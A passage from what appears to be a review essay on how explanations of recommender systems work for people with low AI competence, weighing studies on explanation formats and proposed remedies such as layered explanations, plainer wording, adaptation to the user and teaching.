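Ain and colleagues could also have missed a difference because of their sample. They recruited through universities and academic networks in Germany, Pakistan and Iran, and the average participant was 29. Going by the Dutch survey, even a representative group of 54 would include only about nine people from the two unskilled groups. They chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized difference between the two formats, and detecting whether that difference varies with expertise usually takes many more people. Participants also watched a demonstration before using the system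 during a video call, which probably helped anyone who would have struggled alone.

The choice of outcome also matters. Ain and colleagues asked how transparent the system seemed but didn't test what people had understood. They cite an earlier study by Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert (2021), in which lay users preferred visual explanations but performed better with text. Someone who asked only about preferences would have picked the format that helped these users less.

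But the design of the explanation may also have made expertise less important. CourseMapper's students had just chosen the concepts themselves, so the colours referred to something they remembered, and they didn't need to know what a user profile is. The dashboard's ranking criteria described a model that the managers had never dealt with. If this is why expertise mattered less in CourseMapper, explanations based on something the user deliberately told the system should work for more people. A YouTube viewer rarely tells the system anything so explicit, and "because you searched for jazz" may be the nearest equivalent.

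### Remedies for the people left behind

Researchers have proposed layering the detail in explanations, wording them more plainly, adapting them to the user, and teaching users. No known experiment has tested any of these approaches on people selected for low AI competence, so the evidence for each is indirect.

A layered explanation starts with a short reason and offers more to anyone who asks. Wang recommends it for serving people with different levels of competence, while Kalff and Simbeck list it as an open question and warn that offering several explanations at once could make a dashboard harder to use. Most of Ain and colleagues' participants (36 of 54) said they didn't need the more detailed layer to decide whether to watch a video. The researchers had already left out a layer about how the algorithm works, because most users of an earlier system had found it too technical or unnecessary.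 Layering therefore seems a good way to spare people unwanted detail, but it could widen the gap in understanding if the people who open the second layer are mostly those who already know a lot.

Explanations need more than plainer labels. Kalff and Simbeck replaced technical terms such as "counterfactuals" with "What if?", but low-literacy managers still scored lower. A designer could instead supply the missing background, as in this invented example for a news site: "This site shows different articles to different people. You read three articles about cycling last week, so we picked this one." The first sentence corrects a misunderstanding covered in Wang's survey, and the second requires no knowledge of profiles or algorithms. A study could easily test whether less competent readers would learn more from this than from a standard joint explanation.

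Adapting an explanation to the user requires knowing how competent that user is. A service could ask users, but the HR managers' answers suggest that people judge their own literacy badly. A quiz would be more accurate but would annoy people, and inferring competence from behaviour would mean collecting more data about them, when some already dislike being profiled. Ain and colleagues argue that adapting the format to someone's personality may not be necessary. They may well be right, but their study had too few inexperienced users to show whether adapting it to competence is necessary.

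Wang argues that explanations alone can't close the gap and that teaching is essential. In the survey, each extra point on a five-point scale of privacy skills was associated with about two-thirds lower odds of being an unskilled sceptic rather than an average user. Wang suggests that teaching people to protect their privacy could therefore improve their AI competence, but people who have used computers for years may simply have picked up both. An earlier experiment by Kulesza and colleagues provides better evidence that teaching can work, because a human instructor improved people's control of a recommender. But an instructor costs far more than a one-line explanation, and a 62-year-old who dislikes personalisation and has never looked for the settings is unlikely to take a course on them.
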